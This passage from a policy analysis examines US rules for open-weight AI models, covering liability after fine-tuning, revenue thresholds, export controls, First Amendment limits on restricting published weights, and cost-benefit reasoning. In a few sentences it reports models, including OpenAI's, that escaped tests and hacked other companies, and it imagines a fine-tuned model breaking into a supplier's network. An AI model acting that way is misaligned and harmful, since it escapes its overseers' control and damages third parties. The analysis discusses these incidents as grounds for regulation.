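Suppose Nvidia publishes a Nemotron model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a start-up fine-tunes it with a ten-thousandth as much computing. The July FRONTIER Act's computing threshold for frontier models counts both the original training and any later substantial modification, so the start-up's version could be a frontier model. If the start-up were considered to have "trained" that model, it would become a frontier developer and have to publish a safety report despite its tiny contribution. The bill would have left it to a new Commerce Department official to define "substantial modification" within 180 days.

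Nvidia's responsibility for the start-up's version is less clear. The bill would fine developers for breaking its rules on reports, audits and emergency orders. A developer that ignored the obvious chance that someone would remove its safeguards might have failed to assess a foreseeable risk, but that is different from being liable for whatever the start-up did.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. This rule suits a case in which a closed model breaks out of a test and hacks another company. It is harder to apply when a criminal retrains an open model to attack a hospital, because the criminal intended the attack. The start-up's fine-tuned Nemotron might also break into a supplier's network while doing ordinary work, and a court would then have to decide whether the developer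 was Nvidia, the start-up or both. An open-weight developer could reasonably fear this liability more than the cost of testing, since it cannot supervise a start-up that fine-tunes its model.

Legislators could give the duty to whoever made the last substantial change and require the original developer to test for cheap, foreseeable modifications before release. SB 1047 had a version of this rule, but its $10 million threshold left the original developer responsible for nearly every ordinary fine-tune.

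#### Thresholds and timing

The July FRONTIER Act placed its heavier duties only on companies with both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years. An open-weight company that spent $3 billion of investors' money on a powerful model and earned only $20 million would have avoided the compulsory safety framework and yearly audit, though not an emergency order. This exemption would encourage open-weight start-ups, but a company would qualify partly because it gives its model away, which has nothing to do with how dangerous the model is.

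*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the plan for the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and the draft text followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The Act's main problem is delay. The power to stop a dangerous model would begin almost at once, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 14-fold in that time.

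Representative Sara Jacobs justified the bill partly by pointing to models that had escaped from tests and hacked other companies. The best-known were OpenAI's closed models. Such incidents are good evidence for testing powerful models, but they are not evidence that publishing weights adds to the danger. The bill's three sponsors also gave no estimate of what it would cost open-weight developers. One of them, Don Beyer, said they were still asking experts for advice on the text.

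### Why published weights largely escape export control

The Commerce Department's export rules exclude published technology and software, meaning anything that anyone can obtain without restrictions on passing it on, for example from a public website. According to Lawfare, the rules also exclude fundamental research, but generally not a company's proprietary information or confidential test results. The rules can therefore cover the weights of Claude on Anthropic's servers, but usually not those of a freely available Nemotron model. Chinese military researchers who downloaded Llama broke Meta's licence rather than an export rule.

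The Commerce Department could change its definition so that export controls cover published model weights. It kept some published encryption software under control after relaxing the rules of the 1990s, and in 2020 it did the same for certain ready-to-use files for 3D-printing guns. In both cases officials decided that a file could be dangerous because of what a machine does with it, and that argument also applies to weights. But changing the definition would not recover copies that people had already downloaded.

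Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. For American weights, that would mean applying them before release. Limiting access by nationality proved too hard in June even for closed models, because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time.

### Whether the First Amendment protects publication

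The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means stopping someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. Requiring a licence to publish model weights would be a prior restraint if weights count as speech, which no court has settled.

The main precedent comes from the encryption controls of the 1990s. The State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, share an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. As Lawfare recounts, a district court held that the source code, like the paper, was speech and that the export restriction was unconstitutional. The comparison with model weights is disputed because programmers read and write source code to explain ideas to one another, and nobody can read a trillion weights that way.

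Lawfare has published essays on both sides of the First Amendment question. One argues that language models have a clear claim to full protection because developers make them from human expression. Another, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, calls the constitutional objection to SB 1047 "quite weak", though its authors disagreed about whether the bill was good policy. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, take a middle position. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, yet they still treat a limit on open release as an administrative prior restraint.

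Even if weights are speech, the government could sometimes restrict them. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that computer code was speech, but found that the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A rule against publishing models that help people make biological weapons could rest on the same reasoning. The government would still have to show that the danger was real and that the rule would directly and materially reduce it.

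That requirement makes Chinese models legally important. A court could reasonably ask why the government should stop Nvidia from publishing a model when an equally capable Chinese model is already on Hugging Face. The restriction would be much easier to defend if the model were well ahead of any foreign rival, which is also when the restriction would prevent the most harm.

Procedure also matters. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. The July FRONTIER Act had some of these protections, including time limits and a hearing at which the Commerce Secretary would have had to justify an order. But the developer would have had to request the hearing, and a court would have reviewed the order only if the developer challenged it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating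 AI Model Weights*, recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system because it is unclear how courts will classify weights. Such protections would also reduce the economic cost, because a developer can plan around a 45-day limit more easily than an indefinite delay.

The MONITOR Act is the most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge because it would require approval for every covered model, including harmless ones. The existing state laws are less vulnerable because a developer can publish a model even if officials object to the developer's report.

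### Which decisions compared costs with benefits

NTIA made the fullest comparison of the benefits and dangers of open weights. It asked what publication added to existing risks and explained how new evidence could change its conclusion. The Commerce Department's export rule contained a shorter comparison, supported by the gap between open and closed models. Neither agency quantified the benefits or harms, so their conclusions were judgements about uncertain evidence.

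In his 2023 order, Biden only asserted that the benefits and risks were both substantial, though he commissioned the study that examined them. Newsom likewise asserted harm to innovation in his veto before he asked experts for evidence. The AI Action Plan listed the benefits of open models without comparing them with the risks of publication. The administration published no such comparison when it considered restricting Chinese models in July 2026 or when it backed away. According to Anthropic, it also did not specify the security concern behind the June order.

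The July FRONTIER Act would have made the comparison a legal standard. Independent assessors would have had to judge whether the largest developers had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for its expected benefits to outweigh that risk. But the sponsors did not explain how to compare cheaper software for thousands of businesses with a small chance of an epidemic, or whether to count the benefits of publishing weights separately from those of selling access. Emergency orders would not have required this comparison.

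No official or sponsor in this record estimated how many developers a release restriction would drive abroad or how long foreign developers would need to match a model that Americans withheld.
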